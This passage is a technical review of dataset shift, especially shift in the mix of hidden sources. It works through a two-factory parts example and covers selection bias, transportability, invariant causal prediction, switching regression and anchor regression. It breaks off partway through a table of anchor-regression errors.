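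An average over n parts has only 1/n of the variance of a single part, but the formula for C(x) omits this scaling. It also ignores random variation in how many parts each source contributes. The standard deviation of the number of failures is 3.8 if every crate holds exactly 80 parts from A, but 4.7 if the number from A varies by chance. Neither omission affects the predicted mean, but a buyer would need the right standard deviation to judge whether 45 failures in a crate was a sign of trouble.

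### Selection bias in the language of sources

Sample selection bias and source component shift can look alike in data, and Storkey shows how to convert the one into the other. Under selection bias, the training distribution is

P_train(x,y) = P(v=1|x,y) P(x,y) / P(v=1)

The trick is to let s be the probability of selection, P(v=1|x,y), and to treat all points with the same probability as one source. Selection does not distort the distribution within such a source, since it keeps every point there with equal probability. It only changes how much each source contributes:

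P_train(s) ∝ s × P_test(s)

Suppose the buyer learns about failures from report cards, which customers send in for 90% of the parts that fail and 30% of those that survive. With equal supplies from A and B, 42% of all parts fail. The "sources" are then the parts with a 0.9 chance of being reported and the parts with a 0.3 chance. They make up 42% and 58% of all parts, but 68% and 32% of the reported parts. Formally this is a mixture component shift, although nothing has changed at the factories.

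Storkey does not find the conversion very natural, and the example shows why. One source contains all the parts that failed and the other all those that survived, but this grouping does not explain why any part failed. It results from customers' habits in filling out cards after the event. Source component shift involves a change in the causes of the data, whereas sample selection bias involves a change in the measurement process. Storkey calls this distinction subtle but important.

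What the buyer should do depends on the cause. If the cards are biased, the buyer should find out how often customers report each result and give the cards for surviving parts three times the weight of the others. If the supply has really changed, the buyer needs the factories' new shares. Butler and colleagues point out more generally that a changed mechanism, a shift in a hidden confounder and selection bias can all leave the same statistical signature but require different solutions. The buyer therefore has to know something about how the cards and the parts reach the warehouse.

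### Sources that are easy to tell apart

Storkey remarks that the easier it is to distinguish the sources, the less it matters to model the shift. Sources are easy to distinguish where they do not overlap in x, because only one source produces points at any given x. A change in the mix of sources therefore cannot affect the prediction there.

A formula that Matsuno gives for any number of sources shows how this works. For two factories it reduces to

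P(A|x) / P(B|x) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(x|A) / P(x|B)]

Moving from equal shares to 10% from A and 90% from B divides the odds that a part came from A by nine at every temperature. This makes no practical difference for a hot part if those odds were a million to one, but if they were four to one, as in the original example, the part now probably came from B.

The cases in the table differ in how well temperature separates the factories but have the same four failure rates. The last column gives the number of failures in a new order of 1,000 parts above the number the old predictor predicts.

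| Share of hot parts in A and in B | Predicted failure rate, cool parts | Predicted failure rate, hot parts | Unexpected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.35, then 0.55 | 0.55, then 0.83 | 240 |
| 80% and 20% (original example) | 0.50, then 0.59 | 0.34, then 0.68 | 154 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.595, then 0.599 | 0.21, then 0.26 | 10 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.60, then 0.60 | 0.20, then 0.20 | 0 |

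The remark holds for the total number of failures. The old predictor's error shrinks as the factories become easier to tell apart, and disappears when they separate completely. At that point only P(x) changes, so the mixture component shift becomes a simple covariate shift. A legible factory stamp would have the same effect, because it would be a covariate with a different value for each factory.

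The remark does not hold at every value of x. When temperature carries no information about the factory, the prediction for hot parts has to rise by 0.28, because the chance that a hot part came from A falls from 50% to 10%. In the original example, where temperature carries some information, the prediction has to rise by 0.34, because that chance falls further, from 80% to 31%. A little information about the source can therefore make a particular prediction change more under the shift, and only strong information keeps the change small.

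Complete separation also protects only predictions, not conclusions about the effect of running parts hot. In the last row, hot parts fail less often than cool ones under any mix because A makes all the hot parts. A buyer who ran B's parts hot because of this pattern would raise their failure rate from 0.6 to 0.9.

The shift does the most damage in the first row, where unlabeled data also cannot reveal it. Half of the parts run hot both before and after the change in supply, so the change does not show up in the new temperatures. Storkey writes that the real difficulty is to distinguish the sources and estimate their contributions in the test setting, and that success depends largely on the situation and on prior knowledge of the sources.

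### A Gaussian process for each source

For mixture component shift, the chapter offers its own method, which fits a Gaussian process to each of the 2006 model's two sets of sources, now called source 1 and source 2. This makes it harder to assign points to sources, because a Gaussian process predicts directly from its data points rather than from a few coefficients, as a linear regression does. Moving one point from source 2 to source 1 can therefore change how well all the other points fit. With 200 training points, there are 2²⁰⁰ ways to divide them between the sources, far too many to sum over.

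Storkey uses a variational approximation, which replaces the exact calculation with a simpler one that treats the points' memberships as independent. Each point again gets a responsibility α for each source. The method fits both Gaussian processes to all the training points, but gives each point noise variance σ²/α instead of σ². A point with α = 0.01 therefore has a hundred times the usual noise variance and barely affects that source's curve. The method then recomputes the responsibilities and repeats the cycle, as in the 2006 model.

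Matsuno notes that the method handles only two sources and a single shift, so it does not suit a data stream in which the proportions keep changing. Storkey warns that, because the number of clusters is still hard to choose, the method may well do worse than an ordinary Gaussian process when there is no shift.

He extends the warning to all methods that allow for shift. Assuming no shift is a rigid constraint, which helps when the assumption is true. A model that allows for shift can fit the same data in many more ways, so it may fit noise. The fitted model could in principle include no shift, but maximum likelihood may still select a shift that improves the fit to the data at hand.

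Storkey advises obtaining some outcomes from the setting where the predictor will be used, and keeping a model without shift among the candidates. He considers it negligent to use a predictor without such a check, except where the check is impossible, as for a pollster who must predict a single election. A small sample can be enough. In the case where temperature carries no information about the factory, the old predictor predicts 45 failures among 100 new parts, and about 69 would occur, a gap of nearly five standard deviations. The buyer could tell from this that the predictor was wrong, but not whether the supply had changed or B had redesigned its parts.

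Several training datasets would help more with that question, because a researcher could compare them to see what differs. Storkey points out that some methods for analyzing documents already do this. Latent Dirichlet allocation, for example, treats each document as a mix of the same hidden topics in different proportions and learns the topics by comparing many documents. In his terms, it is a method for mixture component shift, applied to a problem with no outcome to predict.

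## Causal graphs show which relations survive a shift, 2011 to 2015

Storkey drew a causal graph for each kind of dataset shift. From 2011, causality researchers also drew the change itself as a node in the graph, to show which distributions it affects. The relations that still hold after a shift depend on where the change enters the graph. Some shifts invalidate a model that predicts a cause from its effect but not one that predicts the effect from its cause. A change in the mix of hidden sources can invalidate both.

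### Where the source enters

Suppose the source affects only the covariate, and the covariate causes the outcome: s → x → y. As always, the prediction is an average over the sources:

P(y|x) = Σₛ P(s|x) P(y|x,s)

In this graph, P(y|x,s) is the same for every source, so P(y|x), which is its weighted average over the sources, stays fixed when the shares change. P(x|y) does change, because it equals P(y|x)P(x)/P(y) and P(x) has changed. If factory B had the same failure rates as factory A, 0.1 for cool parts and 0.2 for hot ones, then moving from equal shares to 10% from A and 90% from B would not change either rate. But the share of hot parts among the failures would fall from 0.67 to 0.41.

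In another case, the source affects only the outcome, and the outcome causes the covariate: s → y → x. For example, a crack can make a part rattle, and the buyer wants to infer the crack from the rattle. Suppose 10% of A's parts and 50% of B's are cracked, and 90% of cracked parts and 20% of sound parts rattle, whoever made them. The rattle rates, P(x|y), stay fixed when the suppliers' shares change, but P(y|x) changes because it depends on how common cracks are. The chance that a rattling part is cracked rises from 0.66 when the shares are equal to 0.79 when B supplies 90% of the parts.

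If the source affects both the covariate and the outcome, as in the original factory example, P(y|x) changes because the weights P(s|x) change and the rates P(y|x,s) differ between sources. P(x|y) also changes, because it is an average of the same kind with weights P(s|y).

All of this follows from the rule that P(y|x) is sure to stay fixed under a change in the shares, which enters the graph at s, if conditioning on x blocks every path from s to y. Conditioning on x blocks s → x → y but not a direct arrow s → y, and it opens the path s → x ← y, where two arrows meet at x. For example, if B's casings are loose and rattle even when the part is sound, a rattle from B is weaker evidence of a crack than a rattle from A. How strongly a rattle indicates a crack then depends on the shares, even though the factory has no influence on cracks.

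| What the source affects | Graph | P(y\|x) | P(x\|y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only x, which causes y | s → x → y | Fixed | Changes |
| Only y, which causes x | s → y → x | Changes | Fixed |
| Both, and x causes y | s → x, s → y, x → y | Changes | Changes |
| Only y, and x causes y | s → y ← x | Changes | Changes |
| Only x, and y causes x | s → x ← y | Changes | Changes |

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same set of graphs to compare subgroups of patients, with a hidden variable whose distribution differs between subgroups. P(y|x) is the same for every subgroup only in the first row's graph. In the others, they expect a model to predict better if it is given the patient's subgroup, just as the buyer would with a factory stamp.

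### Causal and anticausal prediction

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) named the two directions of prediction. Causal prediction infers an effect from its cause, and anticausal prediction infers a cause from its effect. Anticausal prediction is common. In handwriting recognition, for example, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image, so a program that reads the digit infers a cause from its effect. According to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), the work began with the hunch that classifiers built on causal mechanisms should be robust, and the group then noticed that many classifiers were solving anticausal problems.

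Their main assumption is that mechanism and input are independent. P(effect|cause) contains no information about P(cause), so if one changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change. Their example is predicting how cells splice genetic sequences. The sequences differ between species, but the basic splicing machinery may have stayed much the same through evolution, so a model of it has a chance of working in a new species.

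The first two rows of the table follow from this assumption. A causal predictor can keep its P(y|x) when P(x) changes. An anticausal predictor should learn P(x|y), the mechanism, and combine it with the new P(y), like the spam filter that needed only the new share of spam.

The assumption also has a consequence for semi-supervised learning, which tries to improve a predictor with extra inputs that have no outcomes attached. These inputs provide more information about P(x). Under the assumption, P(x) contains no information about P(y|x) in causal prediction, so the extra inputs should not help there, though they might in anticausal prediction. Schölkopf and colleagues sorted the datasets from three earlier studies by causal direction and reanalyzed the results. In the regression study, extra inputs reduced the error on all seven datasets where the outcome caused some of the inputs (p = 0.016).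 On the nine causal datasets there was usually little improvement (p = 0.65).

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The sorting was subjective, and a p-value of 0.016 is the lowest that a two-sided test of this kind can give with seven datasets. The results of the two classification studies were in the same direction, but only one of eight datasets was causal in one study, and three of 26 in the other.

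When a hidden variable influences both an input and the outcome in a dataset, the 2012 paper groups that dataset with the anticausal ones, because P(y|x) may then depend on P(x). Its theory assumes that there are no such variables. The paper credits Storkey with describing the case where datasets correspond to different values of a common cause, and notes that both P(cause) and P(effect|cause) change in that case. Its argument for causal prediction therefore does not cover the factories, and the paper does not suggest that it does.

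The factories fall outside their formal model. In the model, an effect is a function of its cause and some noise, E = φ(C, N), and they point out that the noise could act as a switch that selects one of several quite different functions. A hidden factory is such a switch. If the factory does not influence temperature, it counts as ordinary noise, but a change in the shares then changes the distribution of the noise, which alters P(y|x). If the factory also influences temperature, the noise and the cause are no longer independent, which violates the model's first assumption.

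Knowing the source of each data point helps a great deal. In a toy example in the supplementary material, two datasets share the function φ but have different noise, and the dataset label is a common cause of x and y. This common cause does no harm because the label is known, so the method can treat the two datasets separately.

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen later summarized the conclusion by saying that invariance of conditionals should hold only in the causal direction. This means the causal direction is necessary for a stable P(y|x), but not sufficient. A reader who assumes it is sufficient will wrongly trust the buyer's old predictor.

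### Selection diagrams

A year before the causal and anticausal paper, Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, asked when the result of an experiment in one population holds in another where nobody can run one. The existing literature mostly listed "threats", or things that might go wrong. They looked for "licensing assumptions", under which the transfer is provably correct. They also complained that machine learning researchers, though worried about mismatched training and test data, rarely let causal knowledge guide the learning.

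Their tool is the selection diagram, which starts from a causal graph that the two populations share. The researcher adds a square with an arrow to each variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations. To leave out a square is to claim that the mechanism is the same in both. Pearl and Bareinboim label the squares S, but a square stands for a difference between populations, not for a source. The factory example has one square, which points to the source s, because only the shares differ between the old supply and the new one.

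Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, explain the method with a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect of the treatment at each age z is the same in both cities, the effect in New York is

P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x),z) P*(z)

where the star marks New York. This is the transport formula. The first factor comes from the trial and the second from a census. The formula is correct if x and z together block every path from the squares to y, once the researcher has deleted the arrows into x, as a randomized trial does. The arithmetic resembles the age adjustment that demographers have used for over a century. What Pearl and Bareinboim added is a test of when the adjustment is valid.

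Suppose the trial recorded language skills instead of age, and these skills differ between the cities. If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos but learn languages sooner, the difference does not change the treatment's effect, and the Los Angeles result holds in New York without adjustment. If the difference in skills reflects a difference in age, the result may need adjustment. Data on skills, treatment and outcome fit both explanations, so choosing between them requires knowledge of the two cities.

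Adjusting for language skills as if they were age can also go wrong, because the effect among people with given skills depends on their ages. A buyer who could see a part's paint color but not its factory stamp would have the same problem. Suppose 90% of A's parts and 10% of B's are blue, and heat raises the failure rate by 0.1 in A's parts and 0.3 in B's. When the factories supply equal shares, 90% of blue parts come from A, and heat raises the failure rate of blue parts by 0.12. When B supplies 90% of the order, only half the blue parts come from A, and heat raises their failure rate by 0.20. The effect among blue parts changes even though paint color affects nothing here and its relation to the factory stays the same.

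In *Transportability of Causal Effects* (2012), Bareinboim and Pearl gave a procedure for deciding whether a causal effect can be transferred under any given selection diagram. The procedure takes the diagram as input, but the data may not determine which diagram is correct. The 2011 paper includes two statistically indistinguishable diagrams, only one of which permits the transfer.

### What heat does in the old and the new supply

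For the factories, the transport formula becomes

P*(y|do(x)) = Σₛ P(y|do(x),s) P*(s)

Within one factory, nothing in the graph influences both heat and failure, so P(y|do(x),s) is that factory's failure rate at temperature x. If each factory supplied half the parts and the buyer made them all run hot, the failure rate would be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. If the buyer kept them all cool, it would be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35.

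| Supply | Parts seen to be cool | Parts seen to be hot | All kept cool | All made hot | Effect of heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 10% from A, 90% from B | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.28 |

The causal effect has the right sign in both supplies, unlike the old prediction, but it rises from 0.20 to 0.28 because the new supply has more of B's parts, which tolerate heat less well. Only the effects within each factory, 0.10 in A and 0.30 in B, are stable. The average effect can lie anywhere between them, so even a perfect randomized trial on the old supply would give the wrong average effect for the new one.

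If B's hot parts had failed at a rate of 0.7 instead of 0.9, heat would raise the failure rate by 0.10 in each factory and therefore in every mix, though the failure rates would still vary with the mix. Pearl and Bareinboim instead assume the worst case, in which any variable may alter the effect, and remark that further assumptions about the form of the relations would permit more transfers.

A change elsewhere can do the reverse, altering the failure rates seen at each temperature but not the effect of heat. Suppose the shares stay equal but factory A runs 50% of its parts hot instead of 80%. The square now points to x. The failure rate goes from 0.50 to 0.41 among parts seen to be cool and from 0.34 to 0.40 among parts seen to be hot, because temperature is now a weaker clue to the factory. The effect of heat remains 0.20. Pearl and Bareinboim prove in general that differences in who receives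 a treatment do not affect its transported effect, since randomization removes their influence.

In both shifts, the mechanism that sets y does not change, but the predictor that uses the cause of failure still goes wrong. An unchanged mechanism guarantees an unchanged P(y|x) only if x includes every direct cause of y through which the change can act. The mechanism here is P(y|x,s), which a buyer without factory stamps has never observed.

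The same thing can happen in medicine. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, imagine a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and from the style of the image, such as its text and coloring. Style reveals which hospital department took the X-ray, but the department was not recorded, and pneumonia rates differ between departments. When a department changes its equipment, the predictions become unreliable, even though people get pneumonia just as before. The only conditional distribution certain to survive the change is the overall rate of pneumonia, which ignores the X-ray. For the buyer of parts, even the overall failure rate changes, rising from 0.42 to 0.61.

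The transport formula would solve the buyer's problem, but it requires the old failure rates by factory and each factory's share of the new supply. If nobody recorded the factory, no observed variable can block the path from the square through s to y. The effect is then not transportable, because two sets of factories could both match everything the buyer has seen, including a trial on the old supply, and still differ in the effect of heat in the new supply.

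### Several training environments

Other researchers focused on prediction and studied how unlabeled data from the new setting could help. In *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013), Kun Zhang and colleagues considered three cases. Target shift is another name for prior probability shift. In conditional shift, P(y) stays the same and P(x|y) changes. In generalized target shift, both change.

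If P(x|y) can change in any way, new inputs without outcomes are not enough to determine how it has changed. The 2013 method therefore assumes that the covariates of each class are only shifted and scaled, as the brightness of a satellite image might be under different light. It did much better than the alternatives at classifying such images. But shifting and scaling cannot represent a change in the proportions of the groups within a class. If a class consists of two equal clusters of points and one falls from half of the class to a tenth, shifting and scaling will not turn the old distribution into the new one.

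Two years later, Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf, in *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, replaced that assumption with one about mixtures. They have labeled data from several "source domains", which are environments in the terminology used here, and unlabeled data from a new one. They imagine that a few elementary processes generate the covariates of each class, and that environments combine these processes in different proportions. If the training environments are varied enough, the new distribution for each class c is a weighted sum of the old ones:

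P*(x|y=c) = Σᵢ αᵢ꜀ Pᵢ(x|y=c)

The weights for each class add up to one, but some may be negative. The method sets these weights and the new class shares P*(c) so that the resulting distribution of x matches the new inputs as closely as possible. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect match recovers the true P*(x|y) and P*(y), provided that no combination of distributions from one class can equal a combination from the others. They regard this condition as mild when x is continuous.

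They developed the method for anticausal problems, but its algebra also applies to the factories. Suppose the buyer has records from two supplies, one with equal shares and one with 80% from A. Hot parts make up 0.40 of the failures in the first and 0.59 in the second. In the new supply, with 10% from A, they make up 0.29, which is 1.6 × 0.40 − 0.6 × 0.59. One weight is negative because the new supply's share from A is outside the range of the old ones.

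Even so, the method would fail for this buyer. It has to estimate three unknowns, the new failure rate and one weight each for failures and survivors, from a single number, the 26% of new parts that run hot. Temperature would need at least four distinct readings. The method also assumes that P(y) and P(x|y) can change independently, which is reasonable under its causal graph, but in a mixture component shift they change together because the shares P(s) change.

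A buyer who knows that there are two factories and that only their shares have changed needs only one weight, for the joint distribution as a whole, and no factory stamps. Hot parts made up 50% of the first supply and 68% of the second, so the weights that give 26% are 7/3 and −4/3. Applying these weights to the two old tables of temperatures and failures gives the exact failure rates, 0.59 for cool parts and 0.68 for hot ones.

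For causal problems in which P(y|x) changes, Zhang and colleagues recommend averaging the predictors from the training environments. That is the best guess if nothing is known about how the new environment differs. Here the average would be 0.43 for cool parts and 0.29 for hot ones, so the buyer would again choose the wrong parts.

In simulations that satisfied the mixture assumption, all three versions of their method made significantly fewer errors than every existing method they tried. The table compares the version that did best on real data against a baseline that pools all the training data.

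| New data | Pooled data, accuracy | Zhang and colleagues, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Product reviews, four ratings | 48.4% | 51.7% |
| Images from Amazon | 51.9% | 52.1% |
| Images from Caltech-256 | 43.5% | 43.3% |
| Images from an SLR camera | 49.7% | 62.4% |
| Images from a webcam | 57.0% | 62.7% |

The reviews covered books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, and the new data for each rating was a random mixture of the four. The mixture assumption therefore held by construction, but the gain was only about three percentage points. The image tests used each collection in turn as the new environment, with no guarantee that it was a mixture of the other three. The method outperformed every other method on two collections and was no better than pooling on the other two. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail for noisy features.

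### Mixtures under other names

General lists of dataset shifts did not keep source component shift as a category. Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to unify the terminology in 2012, with limited success. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), which draws on that work, González, Moreo and Sebastiani still counted at least seven other names for prior probability shift. They describe the consensus list as prior probability shift, covariate shift and concept shift, in which both P(y|x) and P(x|y) change. Butler and colleagues give four basic types, in which P(x), P(y), P(y|x) or P(x|y) changes while the other factor of the joint distribution stays the same.

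These lists sort shifts by which observed distributions change, and a change in the mix can fall under almost any of their categories. González and colleagues discuss plankton surveys in which a broad class of many species grows because one species has multiplied. They call this "local covariate shift", assuming that P(y|x) hardly changes, and note that it would be prior probability shift if someone had labeled the species. The assumption is reasonable if the species look different from everything in the other classes. But if a species looks just like an equally common one from another class and then doubles in number, the chance that a specimen with that appearance belongs to the first species' class rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

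They also simulate "global covariate shift" by changing the ratio of book reviews to electronics reviews. This too can change P(y|x). The word "light" may be praise for a laptop and a complaint about a history book, so if the type of review is unknown, the probability that a review containing "light" is positive depends on the ratio.

The factories fit the definition of concept shift, since P(y|x) and P(x|y) both change. The three-way list is most misleading here, because "concept shift" suggests that the relation between covariates and outcome has itself changed, as when a hospital adopts a new definition of a disease. González and colleagues write that the remedy for such a change is further learning, possibly with newly labeled examples. They set aside cases where P(x) and P(y) change as well, arguing that with nothing left invariant the problem would be essentially unlearnable.

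In the factory example all four distributions change, but the buyer with two old supplies could still work out the new failure rates exactly. P(x,y|s) stays invariant, but it does not appear in a list of observed distributions. Butler and colleagues cover this case by adding "confounder shift" to their four types. In confounder shift, which is equivalent to mixture component shift, the distribution of a hidden variable changes while the mechanisms that depend on it do not.

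The label affects what a buyer does next. If the mechanism has changed, the failure rates of cool and hot parts can each take any value, independently of the other. If only the mix has changed, factory A's share determines both rates, and each stays between the two factories' own rates. A buyer who diagnoses concept shift will throw away the old records and wait a year to see which of the new parts fail. One who suspects a new mix can start estimating the new failure rates on the day the parts arrive, by measuring how many of them run hot.

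## Invariant prediction meets hidden sources, 2016 to 2021

Pearl and Bareinboim's method starts from a given causal graph, whereas Peters and colleagues developed invariant causal prediction to search for an outcome's unknown causes. If the relation between an outcome and its causes is the same in every environment, researchers can look for those causes by checking which relations stay the same. The method assumes that no hidden cause of the outcome changes between environments. A change in the mix of sources violates this assumption, and several later methods tried to relax it.

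### Finding causes by looking for invariance

The method needs data from at least two environments and has three steps:

1. List every set of covariates, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the distribution of the outcome given those covariates is the same in every environment.
3. Report the covariates that appear in all the sets that pass.

For now, we assume that every machine part carries a factory stamp, and we treat the two supplies as environments. There are four sets to test.

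| Covariates | Failure rate, equal shares | Failure rate, 10% from A and 90% from B | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | No |
| Temperature | 0.50 cool, 0.34 hot | 0.59 cool, 0.68 hot | No |
| Factory | 0.18 in A, 0.66 in B | 0.18 in A, 0.66 in B | Yes |
| Temperature and factory | 0.1 and 0.2 in A, 0.6 and 0.9 in B | The same four rates | Yes |

Both sets that pass contain the factory, so the method reports the factory as a cause of failure. Heat also causes failures, but the method does not report temperature because the share of parts run hot did not change within either factory. If A ran only 50% of its parts hot in a third year, its failure rate would fall from 0.18 to 0.15. The set with only the factory would then fail the test, and the method would report both causes.

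The method may miss causes, but if each test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95% every reported covariate is a true cause. This is because the set of true causes is itself invariant, so it passes its test with probability at least 95%. When it passes, whatever the results of the other tests, it must contain all the reported covariates, since these are common to every passing set.

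Peters and colleagues checked this in 100 simulated scenarios with linear relations. Their method kept its rate of false reports below 5%, while the rates of the other methods reached 40% or more. But it gave fewer complete answers. It was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 scenarios, while LiNGAM, which infers causal directions from non-Gaussian noise, was the best in 54.

The guarantee requires that the environments do not act on the outcome directly or on a hidden confounder. They may change anything else, and the researcher need not know what they changed. An environment can even be a blend of several settings, with the distribution

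P_e(x,y) = Σⱼ wⱼᵉ Pⱼ(x,y)

where wⱼᵉ is the share of setting j in environment e. This is the formula for mixture component shift, with settings in place of sources. Blending does no harm here because Peters and colleagues assume that the outcome depends on its observed causes in the same way in every setting. The factories violate this, since hot parts fail at a rate of 0.2 in A and 0.9 in B.

### The best predictor in the worst case

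Invariance also gives a reason to use causes for prediction. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) consider a set of covariates S for which P(y|x_S) is the same in all training environments. They prove that the predictor based on S has the smallest worst-case squared error over new environments that keep P(y|x_S) the same.

The proof pairs any such environment with another that has the same x_S and y but in which the remaining covariates are pure noise. In the second environment, a predictor that relies on those covariates cannot do better than the predictor based on S, whose error is the same in both. If the environments do not act on the outcome, and all its direct causes are observed, those causes are one possible choice of S.

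A model with good worst-case performance can have mediocre average performance. Subbaswamy and colleagues show that a model that uses unstable relations can do better on average if large shifts are rare. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues study a case where one covariate is an effect of the outcome, and the strength of that effect varies between environments. Ignoring the covariate is at least as good as using it, even on average, if the strength varies around zero, but if it varies around some other value, ignoring the covariate is sure to help only when the variation is large enough.

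They also differ from invariant causal prediction in choosing the invariant set that predicts best on held-out data. In the example with stamped parts and two supplies, they would therefore use temperature as well as the factory. If all the environments were identical, they would use every covariate, while invariant causal prediction would report none.

The theorem requires P(y|x_S) to stay the same in the new environment, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that no test on the training data can check this. Suppose a buyer without factory stamps has five years of records, and in each year A and B supplied equal shares and ran their parts at the usual temperatures. P(y|x) is the same in all five years, so temperature passes every invariance test. In the sixth year B supplies 90% of the parts, which changes the failure rates at each temperature. The worst-case guarantee does not apply to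 that year because it covers only supplies in which 50% of cool parts and 34% of hot parts fail.

### Why no set passes without the stamps

Without factory stamps, the buyer can test only the top two rows of the table. With 1,000 parts from each supply, the overall rate and the rate among hot parts both change by more than eight standard errors, so a reasonable test would reject both sets. No set passes, so by convention the method reports no causes.

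This answer is easy to misread, though it is not false. With only 20 parts from each supply, the test would usually reject neither set, so the empty set would pass and the method would again report no causes. An empty report can therefore mean that the environments were too similar to reveal anything, or that they differed in a way the method does not allow. A user has to look at the individual tests to tell which. Peters and colleagues made a similar check in a study of yeast genes, making no prediction for a gene unless at least one set of covariates fitted reasonably well.

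The general reason is that P(y|x) averages over the unobserved causes and the weights in that average change, which is also why the buyer's predictions went wrong. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, make the same point about any predictor that uses only some of an outcome's causes. Observing all the other causes does not help if the hidden cause's distribution changes.

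The hidden cause also does not have to be a confounder. *Switching Regression Models and Causal Inference* (Christiansen and Peters, 2018) gives an example in which y = x + h + noise and the hidden variable h is independent of x. Even so, x fails the invariance test when the average of h changes.

Peters and colleagues suggest handling environments that act on the outcome by accepting a set of predictors if it is invariant in all but a few environments. This could help a buyer whose suppliers' shares changed in one year out of ten, but not a buyer with only two supplies, because dropping either one leaves nothing to compare the other with.

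### Fixed regressions with changing weights

Christiansen and Peters dealt with hidden sources by requiring less invariance. The regression within each hidden source must stay the same, but P(y|x) may change. Suppose the buyer measures each part's wear and temperature on continuous scales, and wear rises with temperature three times as fast in B's parts as in A's. A plot of wear against temperature would show points scattered around two lines. If the suppliers' shares change, more points lie near one line and fewer near the other, but the lines do not move.

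Their model is a switching regression. With a hidden state h that takes the values 1 to ℓ,

y = μₕ + xβₕ + εₕ

where x stands for all the covariates in the set, and each state has its own intercept μₕ, slopes βₕ and Gaussian noise εₕ. A set of covariates is "h-invariant", short for hidden invariance, if the same intercepts, slopes and noise variances fit every environment. The shares of the states can be different in each. The rest of the procedure follows invariant causal prediction: test every set and report the covariates common to those that pass.

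The number of states has to be small. If h could take any number of values, each observation could have its own state, and every set of covariates would pass the test.

The test fits a switching regression in each environment and draws a confidence region around the estimated parameters. It rejects the set if the regions have no point in common. Two complications arise:

- **The labels are arbitrary.** State 1 in one environment may be state 2 in another, so the test tries every way of matching them.
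- **A line can fit one point perfectly.** If a line runs through a single data point and its noise shrinks to zero, the likelihood grows without limit. Christiansen and Peters prevent this by setting a minimum noise variance or by making the variances equal across states.

With enough data, the method has the same guarantee against false causes as invariant causal prediction. The proof requires that the data determine the lines, which they do because the noise is Gaussian. A mixture of different Gaussian distributions can be separated into its components in only one way, apart from their labels. The distribution of wear at a given temperature therefore determines the height of each line there, and the distributions over a range of temperatures determine the lines themselves.

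The original factory example does not meet this condition, because a part either fails or survives. A failure rate of 0.34 could come from one source whose parts always fail and another whose parts never do. If their shares may vary freely with temperature, these two sources can reproduce any failure rates in any supply. Every set of covariates would then pass, including the empty one, so the method would select no covariates. The buyer needs a richer outcome, such as wear, to benefit from the method.

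The model also assumes that the hidden state is independent of the covariates within each environment. The factory example violates this too, since factory A runs more of its parts hot. But in simulations, letting the hidden state influence a covariate made little difference.

Those simulations had two causes of the outcome, one effect of it and a hidden state with two values. The proportions of the two states differed between the three environments, so the data contained a mixture component shift. The method reported exactly the two causes more often as the amount of data grew. It did better than two alternatives, one of which clustered the points and then applied ordinary invariant causal prediction to each cluster.

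When the regressions in the two states were similar and the samples were small, the test rejected the true set of causes in about half of the datasets, when it should have done so in 5%. The method still kept its rate of false reports within 5%. A wrong rejection causes a false report only if some non-cause appears in every set that passes, and this rarely happened. The method found the causes less often as the number of hidden states grew, and with a continuous hidden variable it mostly reported nothing.

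Christiansen and Peters then tried the method on satellite data from North America, with the faint light that plants give off during photosynthesis as the outcome. According to background knowledge, its direct cause is the light that chlorophyll absorbs, and the relation differs between cropland and evergreen forest. They removed vegetation type from the data and used two halves of the year as environments. In several of the smaller samples, up to 390 points, the method selected absorbed light alone. At three larger sizes it also selected incoming sunlight, possibly because absorbed light was measured imperfectly. In the largest samples it rejected every set of predictors, because with so much data the test detects even small departures from the model.

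The fitted model could also recover the hidden source. Given absorbed light as the cause, it assigned more than 95% of the map's grid cells to the right vegetation type. This is encouraging for anyone whose data lack source labels, but the conditions were favorable because the researchers had selected exactly two types and could combine twelve months of data for each cell. The two halves of the year covered the same region, so the mix of vegetation should have been nearly constant. The study therefore tested the method on a hidden source but hardly at all on a change in the proportions.

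### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, gave up on strict invariance and looked for predictors that hold up under shifts of limited size. They use a variable A, the anchor, that nothing else in the system influences. It could be the year, the location or the batch. Let r = y − xb be the prediction error with coefficients b, and let r_A be the part of that error that a linear function of the anchor can predict. If the anchor is just a label for the environment, r_A is the average error in that environment. With all variables centered at zero, anchor regression chooses b to minimize

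E[(r − r_A)²] + γ E[r_A²]

The first term measures errors within environments, and the second, weighted by γ, penalizes errors that differ systematically between them. At γ = 1 the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is least squares. At γ = 0 the method ignores differences between environments. As γ grows without limit, the method approaches instrumental variables regression, which uses only the variation that comes from the anchor and gives the causal effect if the anchor influences the outcome only through x.

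Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden confounder h and an anchor that is −1 or 1 with equal probability:

x = A + h + noise

y = x + 2h + noise

The causal effect of x on y is 1. The noise terms and h all have variance 1. In the new environment, a constant shift in x replaces the anchor. The table gives the expected squared error for shifts of different sizes.

| γ | Coefficient of x | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 4 |
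|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 19.0 |
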